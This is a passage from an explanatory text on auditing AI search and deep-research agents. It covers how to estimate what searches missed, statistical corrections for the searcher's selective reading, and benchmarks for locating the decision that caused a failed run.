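| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | – | – | – |
| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

Grok's web pages don't show its planning, so the last three columns are blank.

The systems have different weaknesses. OpenAI's system covered the request most fully but had the second-highest rate of fabrication. Salesforce's system had by far the best score for ignored evidence but the worst for misattribution and neglected sub-queries. The researchers suggest that it ignores less evidence because it retrieves less. It also answered none of 25 answerable short-answer questions correctly.

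The researchers chose the queries to provoke errors, so these percentages aren't error rates for ordinary use. They ran two open-source agents on a pool of candidate queries, kept the 75 with the highest average error scores, and added 25 that they had made unanswerable by changing a detail. The paper cites 2025 releases of all six systems, so newer versions may behave differently.

The automatic checks seem reasonably reliable for claims, with 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a standard fact-checking test, and 87.3% on a scientific one. For the other measures, two annotators reviewed 20 runs over three rounds while the researchers improved the prompts. By the last round, the annotators found minor discrepancies in about 4% of the units. The researchers appear to have used the same runs to improve the prompts and to check them, so that figure may be optimistic.

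Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, the systems ignored 83.6% of small clusters and 74.4% of large ones. Evidence repeated on many pages was more likely to get into the report than equally relevant evidence from a single page. A new director whose appointment appears in only one filing is therefore at particular risk of being left out. Facts with a single source are a good place for an auditor to start looking for omissions.

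### When an unused document is not a fault

Both rates are high, even for the most relevant material, but much of what the systems ignored probably didn't belong in the report. A page may repeat a fact the report already has from a better source. It may also be out of date, unreliable or about a different person with the same name. Clustering removes some duplicates from the count but doesn't assess whether a source is trustworthy.

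Long searches return many documents that go unused. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 77.5% to 93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, added no new evidence. In 20% to 29% of searches, the only relevant documents returned were ones the agent had already found, and 50% to 70% returned nothing relevant. Failed runs were about two to three times as long as successful ones, so they leave far more unused documents. Many unused results may simply mean that the searcher was struggling to find anything.

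A document can also contribute to an answer without being cited. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) models how the documents returned by one search shape the agent's next query. In the Sydney Opera House example, a short answer might cite only the page on Utzon, even though the agent needed the page on the building to find Utzon's page. The auditor can recognise this by looking for a name or term that appears in the uncited page and then in a later query.

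For each remaining document, the auditor has to judge whether it would have changed the report by adding a fact, correcting one or casting doubt on one. The auditor can't infer this from the pages the searcher opened, since its choices may be biased. In the Larkfield example, the resignation filing is a clear loss because without it the report still lists a director who has left. Missing a second news story about Reyes's appointment would matter only if the story gave a different date.

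## Estimating what the search left out

The log doesn't record documents that never appeared in a result list. If a searcher ran sensible queries and found nothing, the log looks the same whether no relevant document exists or the search engine missed it. To estimate these omissions, the auditor needs a reference from outside the run.

Sometimes a single number shows that a search missed something. If Larkfield's annual report states that the board has nine members and the research report names eight, one director is missing. In *CMASS*, a set of tests for search agents, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to questions whose answer is a list. They accept a list as complete if a document names every member or gives the total, or if they can check every member of a fixed set. For other lists, they search for further candidates, and they don't treat a failed search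 as evidence that a candidate doesn't qualify. They call the result a best-effort judgement.

Most requests have no stated total. The auditor then has four options, which the table lists from the least demanding to the most.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pool several runs | Other runs of the same request | What this run missed and another run found |
| Compare overlaps | At least two independent searches for the same thing | How many documents every search missed |
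| Use a fixed collection | A collection in which people have labelled the relevant documents | The share of relevant documents the system finds |
| Correct for selection | A fixed candidate pool, and the logged probability of each choice | What the whole pool supports, including unopened documents |

### Pooling the findings of many runs

PolitNuggets has no official list of the facts about each politician, so Zhu built one from the systems' own findings. The scoring method, called FactNet, works like this:

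1. A first batch of runs on a politician supplies a starting list of facts.
2. When a later run reports a fact that is not on the list, a judge model compares it with the passages that run archived.
3. If the passages support the fact, it joins the list.
4. Every run gets a score against the final list, leaving out facts already on the politician's Wikipedia page.

The table shows results for runs that started with the Wikipedia text, first for US politicians and then for the others. These are event-level scores, which ignore months and exact titles. Gemini Deep Research ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

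| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.890 / 0.872 | 0.703 / 0.620 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.912 / 0.892 | 0.678 / 0.577 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.896 / 0.867 | 0.529 / 0.579 |
| Qwen-3 225B | 0.816 / 0.760 | 0.383 / 0.310 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 0.811 / 0.748 | 0.389 / 0.276 |

Every system left out far more facts than it got wrong. For a US politician with 25 facts to find, Grok's scores work out to about 18 found, 7 missed and 2 reported in error. Exact details were harder, and Grok's attribute-level recall fell to 0.452 for US politicians and 0.403 for the others.

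Most systems missed more about politicians outside the US, for whom much of the evidence is in other languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception, so the gap depends on the model as well as the available sources.

Zhu checked the judge model in two ways. Four student annotators rescored the biographies of 40 officials, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.87. A separate check of 2,243 accepted facts about 100 officials, using the search service Exa, found 82 errors, or 3.7%. This second check is not fully independent, because Exa also supplied some of the pages for the original runs.

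A high correlation doesn't show that the judge is strict enough, because the correlation would not change if the judge gave every biography the same undeserved bonus. The fact-checking prompt pushes the judge towards acceptance with the instruction "if the evidence is thin or ambiguous, choose 'likely_true'". A false fact that gets onto the list counts as a success for the run that reported it and as an omission for every other run.

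The larger flaw is that the list cannot include a fact that no run found, so measured recall is an upper limit, apart from judging errors. If all the runs together found 80% of the real facts, Grok's measured recall of 0.70 for US politicians would mean a true recall of 0.56. All the runs used the same search service, so more runs of the same kind would also miss any page it didn't index and may not help much. The list can also omit facts that a run did find, as apparently happened with Erik Solheim.

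An auditor can apply the same method to a single report by running the request again a few times, preferably with a different model and search engine. If a new run finds a director whom the report omits, and the source confirms it, the omission is certain. Repeat runs are affordable for small requests, since a biography with Grok cost about 15 cents. If the new runs find nothing more, the report is somewhat more likely to be complete, but all the runs may have missed the same things.

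### What the overlap between two searches shows

Two searches can also give an estimate of what neither of them found. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch some more and see how many are marked. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), C. G. J. Petersen devised it for fish in 1896, and Frederick Lincoln devised it independently for waterfowl in 1930. Loe and Jensen applied it to searches for academic papers in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015). They say most researchers rely on gut feeling to decide when to stop searching.

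Suppose searcher A finds 30 relevant documents and searcher B finds 24, with 18 in common. B found 18 of A's 30 documents, or 60%. If B was equally good at finding the documents that A missed, then B's 24 documents are 60% of the total, and the total is 40. In general,

N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

where N_A and N_B are the numbers each searcher found and N_AB is the number they share. Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different documents, so about 4 are missing.

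The formula gives no margin of error, and it breaks down at the extremes. If B found only documents that A had also found, the formula implies that nothing is missing. If the two shared no documents, it gives an infinite total. Webster and Kemp derived an exact average for the number missed, M, and its standard deviation, σ. If a is the number of documents that only A found (12) and b the number that only B found (6), then

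M = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (N_AB − 2) = 13 × 7 / 16 = 5.7

σ² = M × (N_A − 1)(N_B − 1) / ((N_AB − 2)(N_AB − 3)) = 15.8

The standard deviation is therefore about 4.0. These formulas apply when each searcher stops after a preset number of documents. If both look for everything they can find, the same approach gives an average of about 5. Either way, the searchers may have missed one document or ten, so reporting "four missing" as if it were a count would be misleading. An older estimate by Douglas Chapman, still widely used, gives 3.8 here. Webster and Kemp show that it is always lower than their average.

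All these estimates assume that every document is equally easy to find, which isn't true of web documents. Suppose 20 relevant documents are prominent and 20 are obscure, and each searcher finds 90% of the prominent ones and 20% of the obscure ones. On average, each searcher finds 22 documents and 17 of those are found by both, so the formula estimates a total of 28.5. Together they have found 27, so the auditor would conclude that only one or two are missing when 13 are.

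A shared search engine makes this worse. If another 20 relevant documents are missing from the engine's index, neither searcher can find them, and the estimate in the first example stays at 40 although the true total is 60. Two searchers that run on the same model also tend to write similar queries and choose similar results. The parallel searchers in the Argus experiments mostly found the same evidence, and that much overlap would make an incomplete search look nearly complete.

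The estimate can also be far too high if the searchers had different tasks, as they usually do under a supervisor. If one searches regulatory filings and the other searches news, they will share few documents, which raises the estimate even if each has found everything in its own area. It is better for the auditor to give the same task to two new searchers with different models, search engines and languages than to compare searchers that divided the work, and to treat the result as a minimum.

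With more than two searchers, the auditor can count how many documents only one searcher found (f₁) and how many exactly two found (f₂). If many documents turned up only once, others probably never turned up at all. The statistician Anne Chao devised an estimate of the number missed, which in its simplest form is f₁² / (2f₂). With 12 documents found once and 9 found twice, the estimate is 144 / 18 = 8. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses this kind of estimate to decide when a group of reviewers can stop looking for relevant documents. A supervisor could decide when to stop in the same way, and the auditor could then check the decision by recalculating the estimate. The estimate would still not cover pages outside the search engine's index.

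### Testing against a fixed collection

If people have already labelled the relevant documents in a collection, the auditor can count omissions directly. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this possible for 830 of the 1,266 BrowseComp questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Annotators then marked the supporting text and checked whether the pages were enough to answer the whole question. If they were not, the annotators searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up on the question. The work took 14 students more than 400 hours.

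The researchers also ran Google searches on parts of each question to collect pages that look relevant but don't help answer it. The final collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question. Evidence recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that an agent retrieves at any point in its run.

Since the collection never changes, researchers can hold the model constant and change only the search tools. The table shows the results for two OpenAI models. The GPT-5 rows come from Chen and colleagues, and the GPT-5.4 rows from Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*.

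| Model and search tools | Accuracy | Evidence recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 55.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5, search by meaning | 70.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Tongyi DeepResearch tools | 84.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4, OpenResearcher tools | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4, CORE tools | 94.9% | 94.5% |

With a better search engine, GPT-5 found 17 percentage points more of the evidence. An auditor can't tell from a log of a live web search how much evidence the engine missed, because the log doesn't include what another engine would have returned. The CORE tools search long passages but show the agent only the most relevant snippet from each, and the agent can ask for more of the surrounding text.

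*JevGPT* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the documents containing the answer were retrieved, how many were inspected, how many were passed to the planning model as original text, and how many were cited. The paper's system uses a small, fast model to inspect many documents in parallel. It retrieved about the same share of the documents containing the answer as Pi-Serini, a rival system that also used GPT-5.5 as its planning model, but it inspected more of them and passed more on. It answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for Pi-Serini. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the extra inspection may not explain the whole difference.

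### When the collection is larger

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus are high partly because researchers assembled its small document collection around the questions. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues moved 80 of the questions to ClimbMix, a set of 553 million web documents that NVIDIA built to train language models. They checked whether ClimbMix could support every clue and reworded some questions where it could not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 85.0% correctly, but it retrieved only 12.1% of the relevant documents. Vuong and colleagues found a similar gap on an earlier version with 57 questions, where GPT-5.4 answered 68.4% correctly and retrieved 20.4% of the relevant documents.

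Missing most of the unretrieved documents probably didn't matter, because many documents in ClimbMix state the same facts and the labels include exact copies. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also counted hops, the separate facts needed to justify an answer, and found that the documents GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved supported 75.5% of them. Counting hops is better for an audit. If ten news sites report Ana Reyes's appointment and a searcher reads only one, a document count records nine misses even though the searcher found the fact it needed.

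Nothing the model retrieved supported the remaining quarter of the hops, although it got only 15% of the questions wrong. It could fill some gaps from memory, since it answered 52.5% of the questions without search tools. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a complete search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether agents can answer without evidence by removing all the supporting documents from the BrowseComp-Plus index. An agent that still answers correctly must have known or guessed the answer.

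Across all four sets of questions in *CMASS*, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 34 questions incorrectly when it did its own searching. It answered 32 of those questions correctly when it was given the relevant documents. Better searching could help, but the test doesn't distinguish documents the model never found from documents it found and misread.

The labels have gaps too. In *CMASS*, judge models assessed some of the documents that the three tested agents had retrieved, which favours those agents. A new agent that finds different but equally good documents gets no credit until someone adds them to the labels. Chen and colleagues met the same problem when they enlarged their collection to 9.8 million documents. With one search engine, the share of evidence documents among the top five results for each question fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, but some of the new documents that displaced them may have been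 useful and simply unlabelled.

An auditor can't label the whole web for one report, but can test the system on a fixed collection to measure its usual recall. This shows roughly how much to expect the system to miss on similar requests. For an important report, the auditor can also build a small collection for the part that matters most. The auditor could, for example, read all of Larkfield's regulatory filings since May and check that the report includes every board change in them.

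### Correcting for the searcher's choices

Some tasks require an overall judgement, such as whether a drug shortens colds. For these, the searcher needs a fair selection of studies, but not every study. If the first study it reads is favourable, it may search for more like it and stop before it finds the unfavourable ones. The report's conclusion could then be wrong even if every citation is accurate.

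Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, propose a correction called CESS, short for Causal Evidence Selection Correction. It uses the documents the searcher opened to estimate what the whole candidate pool supports. Each of the N documents in the pool has a score Yᵢ from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it), and the target is the average score:

θ* = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ

Suppose the pool contains ten studies of the drug. Four support it (+1) and six oppose it (−1), so θ* = (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. On each pick, the searcher chooses each supporting study with probability 0.2 and each opposing study with probability 1/30. It therefore picks a supporting study 80% of the time, and the studies it opens have an expected average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, which suggests strong support for the drug even though the full pool is mildly against it.

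CESS starts with a prediction mᵢ of each document's score, made before the search. If m̄ is the average prediction, the target is m̄ plus the average prediction error:

θ* = m̄ + (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)

The auditor knows m̄ but sees the errors only for opened documents. The correction divides each error it sees by N × pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that the searcher would pick that document. Averaged over all possible picks, this gives

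Σ pᵢ × (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / (N × pᵢ) = (1/N) Σ (Yᵢ − mᵢ)

The probabilities cancel, leaving exactly the missing term. The more the searcher favours a document, the more often it comes up and the less it counts each time.

If every prediction in the example is 0, a supporting study contributes 1 / (10 × 0.2) = +0.5, and an opposing one contributes −1 / (10 × 1/30) = −3. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2, which is the true average.

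A real search has several rounds and can stop early. Let K be the maximum number of rounds, T the number that took place, and sₜ the probability that the search gets as far as round t. The raw estimate is

θ_raw = m̄ + (1/K) Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T

If only half of all searches get as far as round four, a document opened in that round counts double to make up for the searches that stopped sooner. The probabilities can change from round to round as the searcher learns more, and the overall estimate is still right on average because each round's estimate is right on average whatever happened before it.

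### Why the correction has to be weakened

An estimate can be right on average and far off in almost every run. The table shows what happens in the example if the searcher makes four picks and can pick the same study more than once.

| Opposing studies among four picks | Chance | Average of opened studies | Raw correction | Shrunk by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.0% | +1.00 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
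| 1 | 41.0% | +0.50 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 0.00 | −1.25 | −0.63 |
| 3 | 2.6% | −0.50 | −2.13 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 0.2% | −1.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

In four runs out of ten the searcher sees no opposing study, and the raw correction still comes out in favour of the drug. With two or more opposing studies, it falls below −1, which no set of studies could produce. CESS therefore moves the raw estimate back towards the average prediction and keeps the result between −1 and +1:

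θ_CESS = m̄ + λ(θ_raw − m̄), limited to the range −1 to +1

λ is a number from 0 to 1, and the last column of the table uses 0.5. On average, the opened studies are 0.82 away from the true −0.2, the raw correction is 0.57 away, and the shrunk version is 0.28 away. The shrunk estimates are somewhat biased, since they average about −0.1 instead of −0.2.

A good result from CESS may come more from the predictions than from the correction. In this example, an auditor who ignored the search and used the prediction of 0 would be off by only 0.2, less than with any of the other methods, but only because the true average happens to be near 0.

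### Documents the searcher could never pick

The correction fails if some documents have no chance of selection, since no weighting can make up for evidence that could never appear. CESS then gives an interval. If ρ is the share of the pool that the searcher could not reach, and θ₊ is the average score of the rest, then

(1 − ρ)θ₊ − ρ ≤ θ* ≤ (1 − ρ)θ₊ + ρ

The lower limit assumes that every unreachable document opposes the claim, and the upper limit assumes that they all support it. Suppose the searcher could never pick two of the six opposing studies. The eight it could pick are evenly split, so θ₊ = 0 and ρ = 0.2, and the interval runs from −0.2 to +0.2. The true value is −0.2, the lower limit, because both unreachable studies oppose the claim. In practice the auditor also has to estimate θ₊, which adds uncertainty.

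Xiao and colleagues tested the interval in simulations where only 3.6% of the documents were reachable. With so few reachable documents, the interval covers about 96% of the possible range, so it is less impressive that it contained the true value all 16,000 times.

### How well CESS works

The main test used 200 medical questions from MS2, a benchmark based on systematic reviews, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two small open-weight models each opened four studies per question. The second test used a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debatable claims from the PERSPECTRUM dataset. The table gives the average distance from the pool's true average, based on the first two documents of each search for the public agent.

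| Estimate | MS2 | Public agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.573 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0.240 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.305 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.229 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and by 60.1% with the public agent, compared with averaging the opened documents. Without shrinkage, the correction did worse on MS2 than no correction.

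Little of the 60.1% reduction can be credited to the correction itself, because the predictions alone achieved about 97% of it with no documents opened. The baseline, an average of only two documents, is also easy to beat. Even with CESS, the estimate fell on the wrong side (for, against or neutral) in 31% of cases, down from 49%.

CESS does more to reduce the effect of result order. The researchers listed the same documents with the supporting ones first and then with the opposing ones first. On MS2, this change moved the average of the opened documents by 0.245 and the CESS estimate by 0.148. With the public agent, the figures were 0.585 and 0.075. Estimates from predictions alone don't change, because they don't depend on the search.

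In a longer PERSPECTRUM test of up to ten rounds, a simpler method was more accurate than CESS, with an error of 0.243 against 0.310. It took the average of the opened documents and moved it three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. CESS was again less sensitive to the order of the documents, so an auditor may prefer it if limiting a search engine's influence on the result matters more than accuracy.

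The method's main practical obstacle is that ordinary searchers don't record the probability of choosing each document, and a model's stated confidence is no substitute. Xiao and colleagues replaced the public agent's search tool with one that picked documents at random from a fixed pool, using probabilities they could log. An operator would have to build something similar before the run. Someone also has to assemble the pool and decide how to score and weight its documents. By default, a poor study counts as much as a good one, so even a perfect estimate of the pool may not give the right answer to the question.

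### Why CESS cannot measure the effect of a search policy

A developer can't use CESS estimates from searches under both policies to determine whether the order of results, or the rule for stopping, changes what a searcher concludes.

Suppose a second searcher has the opposite preference and picks opposing studies of the cold drug 80% of the time. The studies it opens average −0.6, compared with +0.6 for the first searcher, so the choice of policy makes a difference of 1.2. The raw correction brings both searchers' estimates back to −0.2 on average, because that is the mean of all ten studies. The average difference between the corrected estimates is therefore 0. Xiao and colleagues prove that this holds for any estimate designed to recover the same average under every policy.

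To measure the effect of a policy, the developer has to change it and run the search again. The researchers did this on 200 MS2 questions with two ways of choosing documents (by the agent or uniformly at random) and two stopping rules (the agent's decision or a fixed ten rounds). They ran every combination three times with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 runs. Runs of the same question shared random seeds to reduce the effect of chance on the differences between policies.

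The differences between CESS estimates correlated at only 0.24 to 0.27 with the effects of document choice that the researchers measured directly. Those measured effects were fairly consistent across repeated runs, with a reliability of about 0.68, where 1 is perfect. The effects of the stopping rule had a reliability of only about 0.10, although the agents stopped after about five rounds on average, half the fixed length. Three repeats were therefore too few to show, for any particular question, whether stopping early had changed the evidence.

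## Finding the decision that caused a failure, and how well models can do it

A developer who knows what a search left out still has to find the decision that caused the omission before they can prevent it from happening again. The mistake a reader notices first is usually a late one, such as a false sentence in the report, and its cause may be dozens of messages earlier.

### The critical step

The critical step is the earliest decision in a failed run whose correction would make a right answer attainable. *SearchAuditor* gives rules for identifying it. Only a model's own messages count as decisions, so a search result or a web page can never be the critical step. If a tool returned misleading material because the model requested the wrong thing, that request is the critical step. If the request was reasonable, the critical step is the first message in which the model misread, ignored or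 over-trusted the material. Queries that find nothing useful are a normal part of searching, so one counts as the critical step only if it set a wrong direction that the agent kept to.

In the invented run below, the user asks who chairs Larkfield's board today. Larkfield appointed a new chair in October, but the report names the old one.

```
ID    Who           Content
s1    supervisor    "Find out who chairs Larkfield's board today."
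q2    searcher      query: Larkfield board chair
l3    search tool   1. Larkfield website: "Our board"
                    2. News, 14 October: "Larkfield appoints new chair"
f4    searcher      opens the Larkfield website
t5    page tool     "Chair: Tom Hale. Page last updated in March."
a6    searcher      archives the passage; note: "Hale was chair in March"
h7    searcher      handoff: "Tom Hale is the chair (company website)."
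s8    supervisor    closes the gap; asks for Hale's other board seats
q9    searcher      query: Tom Hale director
h10   searcher      handoff: "Hale sits on two other boards."
w11   supervisor    report: "Tom Hale chairs Larkfield's board."
```

The auditor starts at w11 and works backwards, checking whether each decision introduced the error or repeated an earlier one. The report repeats what the supervisor accepted at s8, which is what the searcher wrote at h7. At a6 the searcher still had the facts right, so the error began at h7, when the searcher changed "was chair in March" to "is the chair". Everything after that resulted from the error, including the competent research into Hale's other board seats.

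Neither of the two other suspicious decisions is the critical step. Opening the company website at f4 before the news story was sensible, and the searcher could still have opened the story next. The supervisor could have saved the run at s8 by asking how old the page was, but the error already existed by then, so s8 is a missed check. A developer should still note it, because a supervisor that asks for dates would catch the same mistake from any searcher.

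Small changes to the log move the critical step and change who was at fault:

| Change to the log | Critical step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| s1 asks only for the chair named on Larkfield's website | s1 | Supervisor: bad instruction |
| q2 reads "Tom Hale Larkfield chair", and only old pages come back | q2 | Searcher: poor query |
| a6 reads "Hale is the current chair" | a6 | Searcher: misread page |
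| None | h7 | Searcher: incomplete handoff |
| h7 gives the page's date and mentions the unopened news story, and the supervisor closes the gap anyway | s8 | Supervisor: early stop |

To tell the last two rows apart, the auditor has to compare the handoff with the searcher's own trajectory.

### 1,243 failed runs

SearchAuditBench, which the same researchers released in August 2026, tests whether a model can find the critical step in a real run. They ran eight open-weight models on questions from five search benchmarks, and 1,674 of the 3,500 runs ended in a wrong answer. Annotators discarded about a quarter of those and labelled the other 1,243. They discarded some of the runs because several independent mistakes mattered equally, so there was no single critical step.

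The labelled runs average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, and three-quarters of that text came from tools. A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about three hours to read one run. For each run, an annotator marked the critical step, a short range (4.3 messages on average) of neighbouring messages that would also be acceptable, one root cause, and a repair with three to five requirements. The last column below shows how far through the run the critical step typically came.

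| Root cause | What the agent did | Share of runs | Median position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate mismanagement | Settled on a possible answer too soon, dropped a good one, or never compared them | 27.2% | 50% |
| Search coverage gap | Never looked for or inspected the evidence it needed | 22.8% | 40% |
| Constraint neglect | Accepted an answer despite evidence that it broke a condition in the question | 19.1% | 84% |
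| Unverified source reliance | Trusted a snippet or a weak page without checking it | 16.5% | 59% |
| Entity-relation misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, date or role | 11.3% | 62% |
| Unsupported answer | Guessed, with no more specific cause | 3.0% | 100% |

Overall, 45.9% of critical steps fell in the final third of the run. A person reading a log can use the type of failure to decide where to start. The mistake is probably among the earlier queries if the agents never found the right evidence, but is more likely to be near the end if the answer breaks a condition in the question.

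In one printed case, the agent did not go wrong until just past the middle of its run. The task was to find the smallest cube number that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. No such number exists, because by Fermat's Last Theorem no cube is the sum of two positive cubes. The agent knew that 1729 equals both 1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³, and it noted at the start that 1729 is not itself a cube. Midway through, it reasoned that quizzes often use "cube number" loosely and that 1729 was probably the expected answer. The annotators marked this message as the critical step. The agent then collected more pages about 1729 and took them as strong evidence.

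In another case the run went wrong at the agent's second decision. Kimi-K2.6 had to identify a person from clues about their studies, their marriage and how people treated them on social media. A snippet from a crossword-solving site mentioned a South Sudanese economist, and from then on the model searched only for South Sudanese economists.

In a quarter of the failed runs, the text the agent had retrieved contained the correct answer word for word. This and the low share of coverage gaps suggest that these agents failed more often in handling evidence than in finding it. However, the figures leave out some search failures, because the annotators had discarded runs in which a broken search engine or unreachable pages prevented the agent from getting the evidence.

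Among the eight models, coverage gaps caused about a third of failures in those that made few tool calls and 16% to 19% in those that made many. The models that made many calls failed more often by mismanaging candidates and neglecting conditions. Giving a searcher a larger budget may therefore change the kind of failure more than it reduces the number.

### Three audits and an adjudicator

A model that reads a failed run once tends to settle on a late, visible symptom. The method in *SearchAuditor* therefore has the same model audit the run three times in parallel, with different instructions:

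- The holistic audit reads the whole run with no set procedure.
- The backward audit lists every condition in the question, checks which of them the evidence supports, and traces each unsupported one back to the decision that first let it through.
- The forward audit writes a minimal plan for answering the question, then goes through the decisions in order until it reaches the first one that establishes the failure.

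In the Larkfield run, the backward audit would find no support for the word "today" and trace the problem to h7. The holistic audit might instead choose s8, where the supervisor closes the gap.

An adjudicator, which is the same model with a different prompt, then decides. It receives the three reports, the full run, an outline of every decision, and the original messages around each proposed step. It must cite messages to support its choice, and it can choose one audit's answer over those of the other two. In a final call, the model writes the repair.

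The researchers compared this with simpler methods, including a single reading by the same model. The table gives percentages of all 1,243 runs.

| Auditor | Exact critical step | Within the accepted range | Right root cause | Passed the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single reading | 38.3 | 51.9 | 52.0 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5.5, three audits | 44.9 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, three audits | 39.9 | 54.8 | 50.7 | 24.6 |
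| Gemini 3.1 Pro, three audits | 36.1 | 48.4 | 44.2 | 18.9 |

To pass the whole test, an auditor needs a step within the accepted range, the right root cause, and a repair that meets every requirement. For GPT-5.5 with three audits, the diagnosis was right in 38.05% of runs, and 84.78% of the repairs written for those runs passed:

0.3805 × 0.8478 = 0.3226

So the diagnosis is the hard part. Even the best auditor points to the wrong part of the run about four times in ten.

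On a sample of 300 runs, the full method found the exact step in 49.0%. Three copies of the holistic audit found it in 46.0%, and the full method with a majority vote in place of the adjudicator found it in 44.3%. Those gaps are 9 and 14 runs, so they are modest evidence that varied audits and a reasoned decision help. The full method reads about 276,000 tokens and takes three and a half minutes per run, compared with 69,000 tokens and 39 seconds for a single reading.

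Some of the auditors' errors may be reasonable disagreements. Only one person labelled each run, after another model had suggested where the error might be, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often two people would choose the same step.

### Resuming failed runs with a repair

A repair that meets an annotator's requirements may still not help the agent, so the researchers tested the repairs on LiveBrowseComp, whose 335 questions depend on recent facts. They used failed runs from Kimi-K2.6 and Quest-35B, a smaller model built for research. They cut each run off at the step the auditor chose, added the repair as a user message, and let the agent continue. The table gives accuracy over all 335 questions.

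| What the researchers did with the failed runs | Kimi-K2.6 | Quest-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0% | 9.0% |
| Started again from the question | 40.0% | 13.4% |
| Resumed with a general hint to reconsider | 37.6% | 13.1% |
| Resumed with the repair from a single reading | 36.7% | 12.2% |
| Resumed with the repair from the three audits | 45.1% | 18.2% |

Only part of Kimi-K2.6's rise from 34.0% to 45.1% came from the audit, since starting again without it brought the model to 40.0%. The audit's repairs rescued 17 more questions than fresh starts did. Repairs from the single reading did worse than a fresh start with both models. The researchers' explanation is that a resumed agent still has its old reasoning in its context, so poor advice leaves it stuck in that reasoning.

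They also knew which runs had failed and resumed only those. An operator usually doesn't know this, and "repairing" a successful run could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### False alarms

The auditors in this test knew that every run had failed, so the test didn't measure how often they would report a critical step in a sound run. Suppose an operator has 1,000 reports, 100 of them faulty, and an auditor that flags 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. The auditor would flag 90 faulty reports and 180 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be wrong.

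Other studies suggest that model auditors do flag a lot of harmless behaviour. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, divide errors into system errors and task errors. System errors include malformed tool calls, the wrong tool for a job and blocked pages. Parsing rules first extract each tool call and the reasoning behind it, and a model then checks whether the two match. For task errors in search, a GPT-5 judge chooses among five labels:

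- ignoring evidence already retrieved
- relying on snippets
- stopping too early
- following an unproductive path
- writing ineffective queries

GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the 100 xbench-DeepSearch questions correctly, but the judge found only 19 runs free of errors, so it gave an error label to at least 22 runs with correct answers. The error label was nearly always early stopping, which the judge gave to 75 runs. That label may have been accurate, since an agent can stop too soon and still guess right, but it doesn't identify the cause of a failure.

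Counts of system errors are an even weaker guide, because agents often recover from a failed tool call. On GAIA, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a system error, but the model answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, which is much harder, 25% of its steps contained one and it answered 17% correctly.

*LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) doesn't require knowing in advance which runs failed. A model first checks every answer against the pages the agent cited, and its verdicts agreed with a human reviewer's on 94.5% of 946 answers. Two judge models then look at each round of the search separately and flag content related to a wrong answer. When they disagree, the model used as the second judge also makes the final decision, so that decision is not fully independent.

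In 1,600 runs by 16 models, this process flagged 6,545 rounds and linked 3,664 of them to a wrong answer. Reviewers checked 317 links between a round and an answer and found that in 311 the two shared a specific detail, such as a name, address or price. But a separate audit looked for rounds in which the agent had committed to something wrong. It labelled none, whereas 349 had been flagged automatically.

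Liu and colleagues state that the earliest linked round is not the agent's first mistake. A flagged round can be good research, such as opening the annual report whose list of directors exposes an omission. The flags are useful for finding which rounds to read, but about a third of the wrong answers had no link to any round.

### Logs with a manager and a search agent

All the runs in SearchAuditBench came from single agents, so applying its results to a supervisor and its searchers is an inference. A log split across agents could be harder to audit because the auditor has to match several trajectories, or easier because each handoff is a place to look for an error. The benchmark's logs also contained the models' reasoning. Many commercial systems summarise this reasoning, and it can leave out the real cause of an action.

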